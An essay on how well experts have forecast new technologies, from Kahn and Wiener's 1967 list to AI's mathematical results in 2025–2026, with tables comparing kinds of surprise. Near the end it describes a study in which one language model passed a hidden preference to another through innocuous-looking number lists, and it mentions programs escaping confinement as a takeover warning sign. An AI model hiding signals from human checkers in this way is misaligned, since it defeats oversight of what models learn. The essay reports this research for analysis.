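Muehlhauser tried to fault the pessimists without counting their failures. Scientists he talked to would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then tell him that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. In *Overconfident Pessimism* he argued that nobody can "simultaneously claim to know little about the future" and set strong lower bounds on when a technology will arrive. Ignorance should widen the range of dates in both directions. He thinks people miss this because a confident "it won't happen soon" feels like proper scientific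 doubt, although it is also a prediction.

Muehlhauser's first version accused these scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could know that without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He withdrew the accusation and explained in a note that he would need to know how their other predictions had turned out. He kept the charge of inconsistency, which doesn't depend on their track record.

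Suppose a scientist has so little idea when a breakthrough will come that they give it a 1% chance every year. The probability that fifty years pass without it is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which is too low to support a confident denial that it will happen in that time. To be 95% sure, the scientist would have to put the yearly chance at about 0.1%, and justifying a figure that low takes a good deal of knowledge.

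Sometimes people have that knowledge. Nobody can say when a spacecraft will first reach another star, but one that left today at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than forty years to reach the nearest. We can calculate that lower bound from the distance and the speed without knowing the arrival date. So Muehlhauser's argument works against people who say "fifty years" only because they can't see how to do the thing.

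### Forecasts that something would happen

Muehlhauser later worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he looked for the missing track records. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he writes that most arguments he had seen on the question were anecdotal. People cite a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight to argue that long-range forecasting is feasible, or a few that failed badly to argue that it is hopeless.

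The most famous list of forecasts that somebody has scored in full is from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It names 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rate each item as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

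The best-rated items included cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener did far better in computers and communications, where about 80% of their forecasts were correct. Albright credits long-running trends in the underlying technology, in which falling costs let more people experiment and their work lowered costs further.

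All 100 items say that something will happen, so every error is a prediction of something that did not happen. The economist John Kay discusses some of these predictions in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Kahn and Wiener expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. Kay points out that travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could cross in six hours by jet in 1969, but thirty years later the service was essentially the same, with more comfortable seats. Someone in the mid-1960s who projected recent progress in transport, materials and medicines forward would have predicted far more than actually happened.

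How bad a score of 45 is depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) works out their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. If the 25 were less likely than the main list, they must have put each of the 100 forecasts on the main list above 83%, which fits their remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. At least 83 should then have come true. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions are right 70 to 80% of the time, so the professionals did considerably worse.

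Kahn and Wiener have some excuses. They wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, though their list reads as if they were. Many items are so vague that the panellists differed widely over how many had happened. A rating of "Not Yet" also covers both mistakes about timing and ideas that will never work. Muehlhauser mainly regrets that nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 items, so we can't tell which successes were easy to predict.

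Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored forecasters he had not selected for success or failure. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked the predictions that were old enough to judge. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to score. Buckminster Fuller made only a few checkable predictions, including that people would travel by radio, and got none of them right.

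Again, nearly all the errors were predictions that something would happen. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He started from a claim that it was already adding almost half a year annually. Luu gives the actual figures as 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and most of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

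Luu's percentages are less reliable than they look. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, writing that 115 of 147 predictions had proved correct and 12 more "essentially correct". Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%. Luu gives his reasons, but the two scores differ by a factor of twelve, so most of the result comes from the rules for marking. His sample is also biased, because people become famous futurists by making exciting predictions, and the list therefore leaves out cautious specialists who expected modest improvements in their fields.

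### Forecasts that nothing would change

These lists contain very few denials, but we can still use them to work out how often a sceptic would have been right. A sceptic who answered "no" to all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's items would have been right about 55 times, more often than Kahn and Wiener were, but wrong about four times out of five in computers and communications. On Kurzweil's list, as Luu marks it, answering "no" to everything would have been right 93% of the time. The error rate for denials therefore depends on the field and on who drew up the list.

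Experts don't deny everything, and they ought to do better than a sceptic who does. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Wise (1976). *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay as they were did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. General technical expertise helped only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

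If that is right, it supports Ord and Yudkowsky more strongly than their own examples do, because Wise did not select forecasts for being wrong, and in his sample forecasts of no change were no more likely to be right than forecasts of something new. But the lack of a significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal one, and someone who expected the horse to remain the main means of transport was not necessarily calling the car impossible. Wise's result is also in some tension with the earlier evidence about flight, where people who followed the work closely judged it better than famous outsiders did.

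Other evidence points to excessive caution. *Conservatives* reprints a passage that F. H. Clauser wrote in 1967, the year of Kahn and Wiener's book. Clauser wrote that whenever somebody goes back over old forecasts of aircraft speed, engine power or radar range, engineers and scientists "invariably" turn out to have been too conservative. In his account, their immediate problems look so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier just ahead, where progress will level off.

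Clauser gives no counts, but he and Kay needn't contradict each other. Engineers may underestimate the next figure for a machine they work on, while futurists overestimate which new kinds of machine will appear. Clauser's choice of aircraft speed was also a little unlucky because, by Kay's account, speeds for ordinary airline passengers levelled off within a few years of when Clauser wrote.

One forecaster in Luu's study, the economist Bryan Caplan, specialises in betting against other people's bold predictions, and he had won every time. But Luu added him and some other better forecasters from memory, for contrast, because every futurist on the Wikipedia list had scored badly. Caplan also chooses which bets to take. His perfect record is no better evidence about denials in general than Rutherford's failed denial, because both examples were picked for how they turned out.

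### Developments that nobody listed

For the middle conclusion, the important errors are omissions, because a capability no one foresaw won't be on anyone's list. A useful older source is *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which the US National Resources Committee published in 1937. Time's *Whither Technology?* reports that it ran to 450,000 words and that President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise. The research director was William Ogburn, a Chicago sociologist who had earlier directed President Hoover's committee on social trends, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013).

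The committee wanted planners to begin studying thirteen inventions at once, and a newspaper article of the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists them:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- cotton-like and wool-like fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission (fax)
- the automobile trailer
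- petrol made from coal
- aircraft capable of steep flight
- "tray agriculture", which means growing crops without soil

No one seems to have scored this report formally, but its list looks good in hindsight. The cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, photoelectric cells, synthetic rubber and television all became important in American life within about thirty years, and fax machines did in the 1980s. The other six had smaller uses than the committee hoped. Petrol from coal, for example, fuelled German forces in the Second World War but never caught on in the United States. The newspaper's summary contains no claims that anything was impossible, so there were none to check.

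The committee had made its task easier than Kahn and Wiener's, because all thirteen inventions already existed in some form. It mainly asked how they would affect society, including whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus labour to northern and western cities and whether air conditioning would bring factories to hot places. Both happened on a large scale, though other causes contributed. Wise found that Americans of this period predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself, so the committee either did better than most or benefited from asking questions instead of making predictions that could turn out false.

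The committee's list of thirteen omits nuclear energy, the jet engine, radar, antibiotics and the electronic computer, all of which were in use within ten years. None of these was a kind surprise, because somebody had already thought of each by 1937. Wells had written about atomic bombs, and Szilard had his secret patent. Frank Whittle ran his first jet engine in England that April, and the British were secretly building a chain of radar stations. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin nine years earlier, and Alan Turing had just published his description of a universal computing machine. The committee had either not heard of these ideas or not taken them seriously.

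The report's rule of thumb would have misled the committee even if it had known about Whittle's jet engine. For the nineteen inventions voted most useful among those introduced between 1888 and 1913, the committee found average delays of 24 years from the first working model or patent to practical use, another 14 to commercial success and another 12 to important use. By that rule, Whittle's engine would have become important in 1987, yet jet fighters were in combat by 1944. The nineteen inventions were a sensible sample, but they came from peacetime, and the committee's readers would soon be at war.

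The record for 1967 is less clear. Kay says that Kahn and Wiener missed miniaturisation, and that they imagined people using terminals connected to a giant central computer instead of owning cheap machines. He calls electronics the one area where someone projecting past progress would have expected too little. Computers and communications could still score 80% because Albright marked only the items on the list. Most of the things Kahn and Wiener named arrived, along with much that they had not named. But their list did include home computers to run a household and two-way pocket phones, so they mainly underestimated how cheap and widespread the technology would become. Nobody has done the opposite check of listing the most important innovations of 1967 to 2000 and counting how many appear among the hundred.

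AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looks for sudden jumps in measured performance and does not use forecasts. The size of a jump is the number of years by which progress ran ahead of its previous rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine raises it to 800. At the previous rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

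*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a hundred-year jump as an event that adds more to some measure than another century would have added on the old trend. AI Impacts measured 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and at least a hundred years in 15. After it discarded cases where the earlier trend was too irregular to support a clear expectation, 12 trends (32%) still had a jump of at least a hundred years. Ten events accounted for all of these. The first nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the old trend, and the black ceramic superconductor of 1987 was a jump of 140 years.

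The researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so they present 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general. To reduce this bias, one forecaster took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump. That sample is fairer, but the judgments rest on one person's reading of encyclopaedia articles. Both results suggest that sudden progress is unusual but not extremely rare.

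However, jumps on a graph don't reliably show what surprised people at the time. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 put the speed of messages across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of trend, but its backers had announced their plans and had publicly tried and failed to lay a cable the year before. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain just one jump of more than ten years, in 1956, although the aeroplane itself had astonished people. Whether a technology appears as a jump also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were an advance in explosive power per dollar. Kokotajlo suggested checking how many of the jumps had surprised informed people at the time, which would make the list a record of how well people foresaw them.

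A study of trends still could not reveal a surprise in kind, because researchers can plot a trend only for something people were already measuring and trying to improve, such as bridges, ships, guns and bombs. In 1890 nobody was measuring progress in seeing through flesh, so there was no earlier trend to compare X-rays with.

### Why nobody knows the error rate for denials

In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser tried to learn from the whole record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value. He found only a few systematic studies. He then paid for a new one, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, and had trouble drawing lessons from that as well.

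Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging old forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. That might mean one vaccine against everything, which doesn't exist, or the widespread use of many vaccines, which does. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Usually nobody planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

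The forecasts that can be checked tend to be about quantities people were already tracking. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. Both look excellent, but the second shows why forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline. The level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overstated the rise by about a quarter, and extending the previous few years' trend in a straight line might have done as well or better.

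This pattern also affects what the studies find. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. A writer in War on the Rocks who has scored military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead is optimistic for a similar reason, and shows a combined measure of the performance of direct-fire weapons rising steadily for 700 years. These results are encouraging for predicting how far a gun will shoot, but they are much weaker evidence about predicting whether something else will replace the gun, which is the sort of question Rutherford and Newcomb were answering.

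The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his studies of political experts. He gave them questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. People often quote him for the claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined towards chance by less than he had supposed. But the long-term forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly looked three to five years ahead, and they concerned elections, growth rates and defence budgets, not new inventions.

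The number needed for Aird's argument is still missing, but a historian could find it with existing methods. They could go through every issue of a few scientific and engineering journals from, say, 1900 to 1960 and record each statement that a proposed technology was impossible or at least a certain number of years away, along with the reason given. They could then check what happened. Wise came closest to doing this, but he mixed denials with other forecasts of no change. The results would give people a starting point for judging new denials. Separate rates for denials that cite a physical law and denials that cite only failed attempts would be even more useful. The survey would not measure how often kind surprises occur, because experts don't issue denials about things that no one has proposed.

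## Surprises in AI itself, 2016 to 2026

Unlike the histories of flight and atomic energy, the history of AI includes forecasts that people wrote down with probabilities, on questions that have since been answered.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups gave to this and to the scores that language models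 reached on three standard tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so a single misjudgment about that could explain all four estimates. We therefore can't multiply the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent, which would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The misjudgment was still large, and nobody picked these questions because of how they turned out. The participants who forecast best in the short run held no consistent view about long-run dangers, so short-run accuracy doesn't tell us whose view of those dangers to trust.

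Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems were also too slow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) showed a median forecast of August 2035 for an AI to solve one alone and have the proof published in a journal. On a related Metaculus question posted by the user isinlor (2020), the median forecast in November 2025 for anyone at all to solve the next one was September 2031, with only a one in four chance before October 2028.

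In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. It can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the solution ran to 166 pages, used at least $15 million of computing, and built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered.

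A few forecasters came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that a panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 20.4% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, said 40%. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution. A rival company produced the Navier–Stokes solution about twenty months after that remark.

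Mayland gave only a 2% chance of the same thing happening by 2027, because the question followed the rules of the institute, which waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. He will almost certainly be right, but his forecast could still leave a reader badly informed about what machines can do, because AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in 2025 that AI would not write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* describes.

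### The Riemann hypothesis

Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes a distinction that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala drew in 2012 between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work such as making a video game or fitting more components on a chip, where many people's efforts average out to a fairly predictable rate of progress. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would estimate how long that would take.

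The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, called it very probable, and set it aside after what he described as "fleeting vain attempts" at a proof. There are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that count is off by at most about 20 billion.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that such a problem really is far off when easier results that should be provable first look just as hopeless, as the Lindelöf hypothesis did compared with the Riemann hypothesis. By this test, the Riemann hypothesis stopped looking remote only in the autumn of 2026. It says that the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line, but could not rule out zeros arbitrarily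 close to that limit. By October, AI had proved that they lie at most 3/8 away, which is much weaker than the full hypothesis but far stronger than anything people had proved. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁰ to roughly (10²⁰)^(7/8), or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

Even then, few expected the rest so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked him how much longer an AI would need, and suggested "several more years". He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had released a proof.

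The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certifies the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's shared library, and several checking programs written in different languages verified the steps.

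The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was a timing surprise. Mathematicians had wanted it for 167 years, and at least one had described the form it would take. In a June 2023 lecture, *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich imagined an AI producing "a million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" that mathematicians would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand. He called this a nightmare and "distant science fiction". Such a proof appeared three years and five months later. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that a much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed within five days.

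Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when the insight would come, but their distinction between insight and grind may be less sharp than it seemed. If a company can produce insights by using more computing power, insights may start to arrive as steadily as the results of grind. Hassabis's forecast about Millennium problems did well, and he could see how fast his own company's systems were improving.

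### Conjectures that turned out to be false

Mathematicians sometimes conjecture that something cannot be done, and somebody may later prove them right or wrong. Several such conjectures were disproved in 2026, and each disproof was a possibility surprise.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that no method of multiplying two n-digit numbers could take fewer than about n × log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released a faster method, one of 372 results it published on the same day. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers a billion digits long, that would save less than one step in a trillion.

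The same batch included an equally tiny improvement for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and had needed about N × log N steps since the 1960s. Seven weeks later OpenAI cut the number of linear steps to about N × √(log N) and proved that no method could do essentially better. For a signal of a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method needs roughly a quarter as many steps, ignoring constant factors. October's result was useless in itself, but it would have been a mistake to expect the same of the next one.

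The same October release settled a question Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its data if it could consult the right table of answers. It can, but nobody knows how to build the tables efficiently. Most specialists had expected the answer to be no.

In May, an AI had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The AI found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He also bet that progress was not about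 to plateau and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed, and within six months he was proved right.

Experts have also overestimated what is possible. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps by the method students learn, and since 1969 computer scientists had been reducing the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it could come down to 2. In November OpenAI proved that the limit is 9/4. For tables with a million rows, that means about 30 trillion steps instead of the trillion they had hoped for, again leaving out constant factors. The proof covers even methods nobody has thought of, so no superintelligence will beat this limit.

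### Moves and proofs that experts did not recognise

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game go. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about one time in ten thousand. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game. This was a method surprise, because the goal of winning was familiar but the way AlphaGo pursued it was not. Professionals soon understood the move well enough to copy the idea.

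*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would usually follow strategies people recognize, but carry them out better. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under a day and beat the chess program Stockfish, losing only 24 of 1,200 games. But it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could follow most of its moves. The main lessons for human players were to push the pawn at the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns. The post infers that a superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their supplies, much as a consultant would, but would plan better.

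The post also argues that superhuman skill can't overcome a large enough handicap. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and a grandmaster's at 2,500, and estimates that playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points. AlphaZero would then be rated 1,000 points below the grandmaster and, by the usual rating formula, would score about 0.3 points in a hundred games. That score is probably an underestimate, because programs trained specially to play without a queen have since beaten grandmasters in some fast games by setting problems that people find hard under time pressure.

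Commenters objected that go looks different from chess. One suggested ranking games by how rich their strategies are. Perfect play at noughts and crosses contains no surprises, superhuman chess contains some, and superhuman go contains more. On that trend, a superintelligence acting in the world, which is far richer than any board game, would be harder to follow than AlphaGo. Humans have also beaten a superhuman go program with a surprising strategy. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by slowly encircling its stones in a way it failed to detect. Another program had found this strategy by searching for KataGo's weaknesses.

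The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture tests whether experts can follow a machine's ideas once they see them, and it is a harder test than move 37. Proofs in this field usually encode each possible answer to a puzzle as a long string of symbols, so that a checker can tell whether the string is genuine by reading only a few of its symbols. One standard scheme, the long code, uses strings of 2^k symbols when there are k possible answers, so ten possible answers require strings of 1,024 symbols. OpenAI's proof uses a new code, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz described as "not the long code, not the short code", but "some alien craziness", in messages that Aaronson reprints.

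On the first evening even she could not follow the proof, partly because the paper was badly written. It scattered its claims and cited irrelevant work. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, Astra pieced together an answer from all over the paper. But she also complained that the proof used earlier results without explaining how they could apply "despite impossibility results". She had a correct strategy in front of her and a specific reason to doubt that it would work, which is closer to strong uncontainability than anything in chess or go.

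It is limited evidence for two reasons. She was reporting a first reaction, and specialists may come to find the code natural, as go players did with move 37. Lean could also confirm that the proof was right before anyone understood it. Nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan or a proposed medicine, so a reviewer would have to rely on judgment. Specialists were also making progress themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

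### What the sceptics ruled out

In a 2017 MIT Technology Review essay, Rodney Brooks discussed programs that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who can do that can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks wrote that the computers "have no chance of answering those questions". Today's chatbots can answer all of them when given the photograph.

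This was an accurate description of the labelling programs of 2017, which could produce only labels, though people sometimes quote it as a failed prediction. Brooks was warning against assuming that a machine with one human skill has the related ones too, which was good advice at the time. He went further when he called the success of deep learning, the technique behind those programs, "an isolated event", though he allowed that there might be other such events. Deep learning on a much larger scale later produced the chatbots.

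A later denial is harder to defend. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "cannot reason at all". He means that they don't reason the way people do, and he says that using the word for them leads to gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work. But denying that they reason has led to worse predictions. Someone who took him at his word would not have expected these systems to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

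In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of the future is unpredictable for anyone, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted.

The best test so far comes from Metaculus, which matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on geopolitical and other questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second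 quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

In another comparison, ForecastBench, AI has probably drawn level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not yet compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true then, but that the models are now close. In September, AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

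Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, because the bots have only matched human forecasters, not outperformed them. But both sides should expect a tie at this point. The bots will stay roughly where they are if there is a limit near the human level and pull ahead if there isn't, and the change since spring is too small to tell which is happening. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extrapolated the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027, so the next year or so should show who was right.

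### Forecasts that were too optimistic

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Five years later radiologists were still reading scans, and in 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in radiology, a record. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both forecasts as missed, along with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

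Amodei was wrong mainly about the date, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Hinton's mistake was larger. Programs learned to match doctors at finding certain diseases on certain kinds of scan, but radiologists also handle unusual cases, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hospitals and regulators also change slowly.

The ledger lists four of the five forecasts settled by September 2026 as missed. These misses don't refute the institute's finding that forecasters expected too little, because the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions and so has the same bias as Luu's list of futurists. The two sets of errors also concern different kinds of work, since forecasters underestimated AI where a computer or an answer sheet could mark its answers, as with olympiad problems, and overestimated it where it had to replace people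 in a workplace. An AI can practise on marked problems millions of times in a training run, but it can't practise running a radiology department in the same way.

### Whether any of it was a surprise in kind

In 1948 Alan Turing listed things a thinking machine might do: play games such as chess, learn languages, translate, break codes and do mathematics. Nearly everything that has astonished people about AI since 2016 is on that list. People had imagined even the alarming developments. Aaronson remembers sceptical computer scientists saying in about 2006 that if AI were ever going to take over the world, there would be warning signs first, such as programs breaking out of confinement, hacking websites together, and solving Millennium problems. The sceptics named these things because they seemed so remote.

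The way AI reached these goals was more surprising. Hardly anyone in 2006 expected that a program trained mainly to predict the next word of a text could translate, write software and prove theorems. But that was a method surprise, because people had already wanted machines that could do each of those things.

The best candidate for a surprise in kind is minor and rather odd. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a simple format and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared only when the two models started from the same or nearly the same original, which suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's inner workings. People have hidden messages in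 innocent-looking text for centuries, but nobody had set out to make one model transmit a preference to another through meaningless numbers. A person checking the lists would have seen no reason to reject them.

AI has produced many surprises in timing, possibility and method, but at most one or two small surprises in kind. That counts slightly against the middle conclusion. Companies train AI on goals they have already named and measure it with tests they have already written, so a capability nobody had named could easily go unnoticed. The systems have also been ahead of the best mathematicians for only a few months, and in most other work they are not clearly ahead. Suppose the chance of a clear surprise in kind by now was 20% if the middle conclusion is true and 5% if it is false. Not having seen one then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which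 would lower a 50% probability to about 46%.

A benign surprise in mathematics might look like the second of Kontorovich's imagined futures, in which AI invents its own definitions and theorems, far ahead of anything people can understand or use. The new code in the Unique Games proof is a small step in that direction, though its makers built it for a problem that people had set. The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. Some of them may contain ideas with uses that nobody has thought to look for, just as Röntgen's glass tubes had such uses before 1895.

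## What the cases share and what they leave unproved

Here is how nine of the surprises compare:

| Case | Kind of surprise | Goal already named? | Existence proof in nature? | Grounds of denial | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stars are made of, about 1860 | Possibility and method | Yes, as a question | No | No known way to find out | Comte and those who agreed with him |
| X-rays, 1895 | Kind | No | None known | None | Everyone |
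| Powered flight, 1903 | Timing; possibility for some | Yes | Birds, though none as heavy as a person | Weight limits that covered only some designs | Eminent outsiders and, for a time, Wilbur Wright |
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1942 | Timing and method; possibility for some | Yes | Partly: radium and the sun release nuclear energy | No known reaction would do it | Most physicists |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Method | Yes | No | Older materials needed far colder conditions | Physicists |
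| Gene editing with CRISPR, 2012 | Method | Yes | Yes: bacteria cut viral DNA this way | None on record | Biologists |
| AlphaGo's move 37, 2016 | Method | Yes | Yes: people win at go | It looked like a mistake | Professional players |
| Preferences passed on through lists of numbers, 2025 | Kind, on a small scale | No | No | None | AI researchers |
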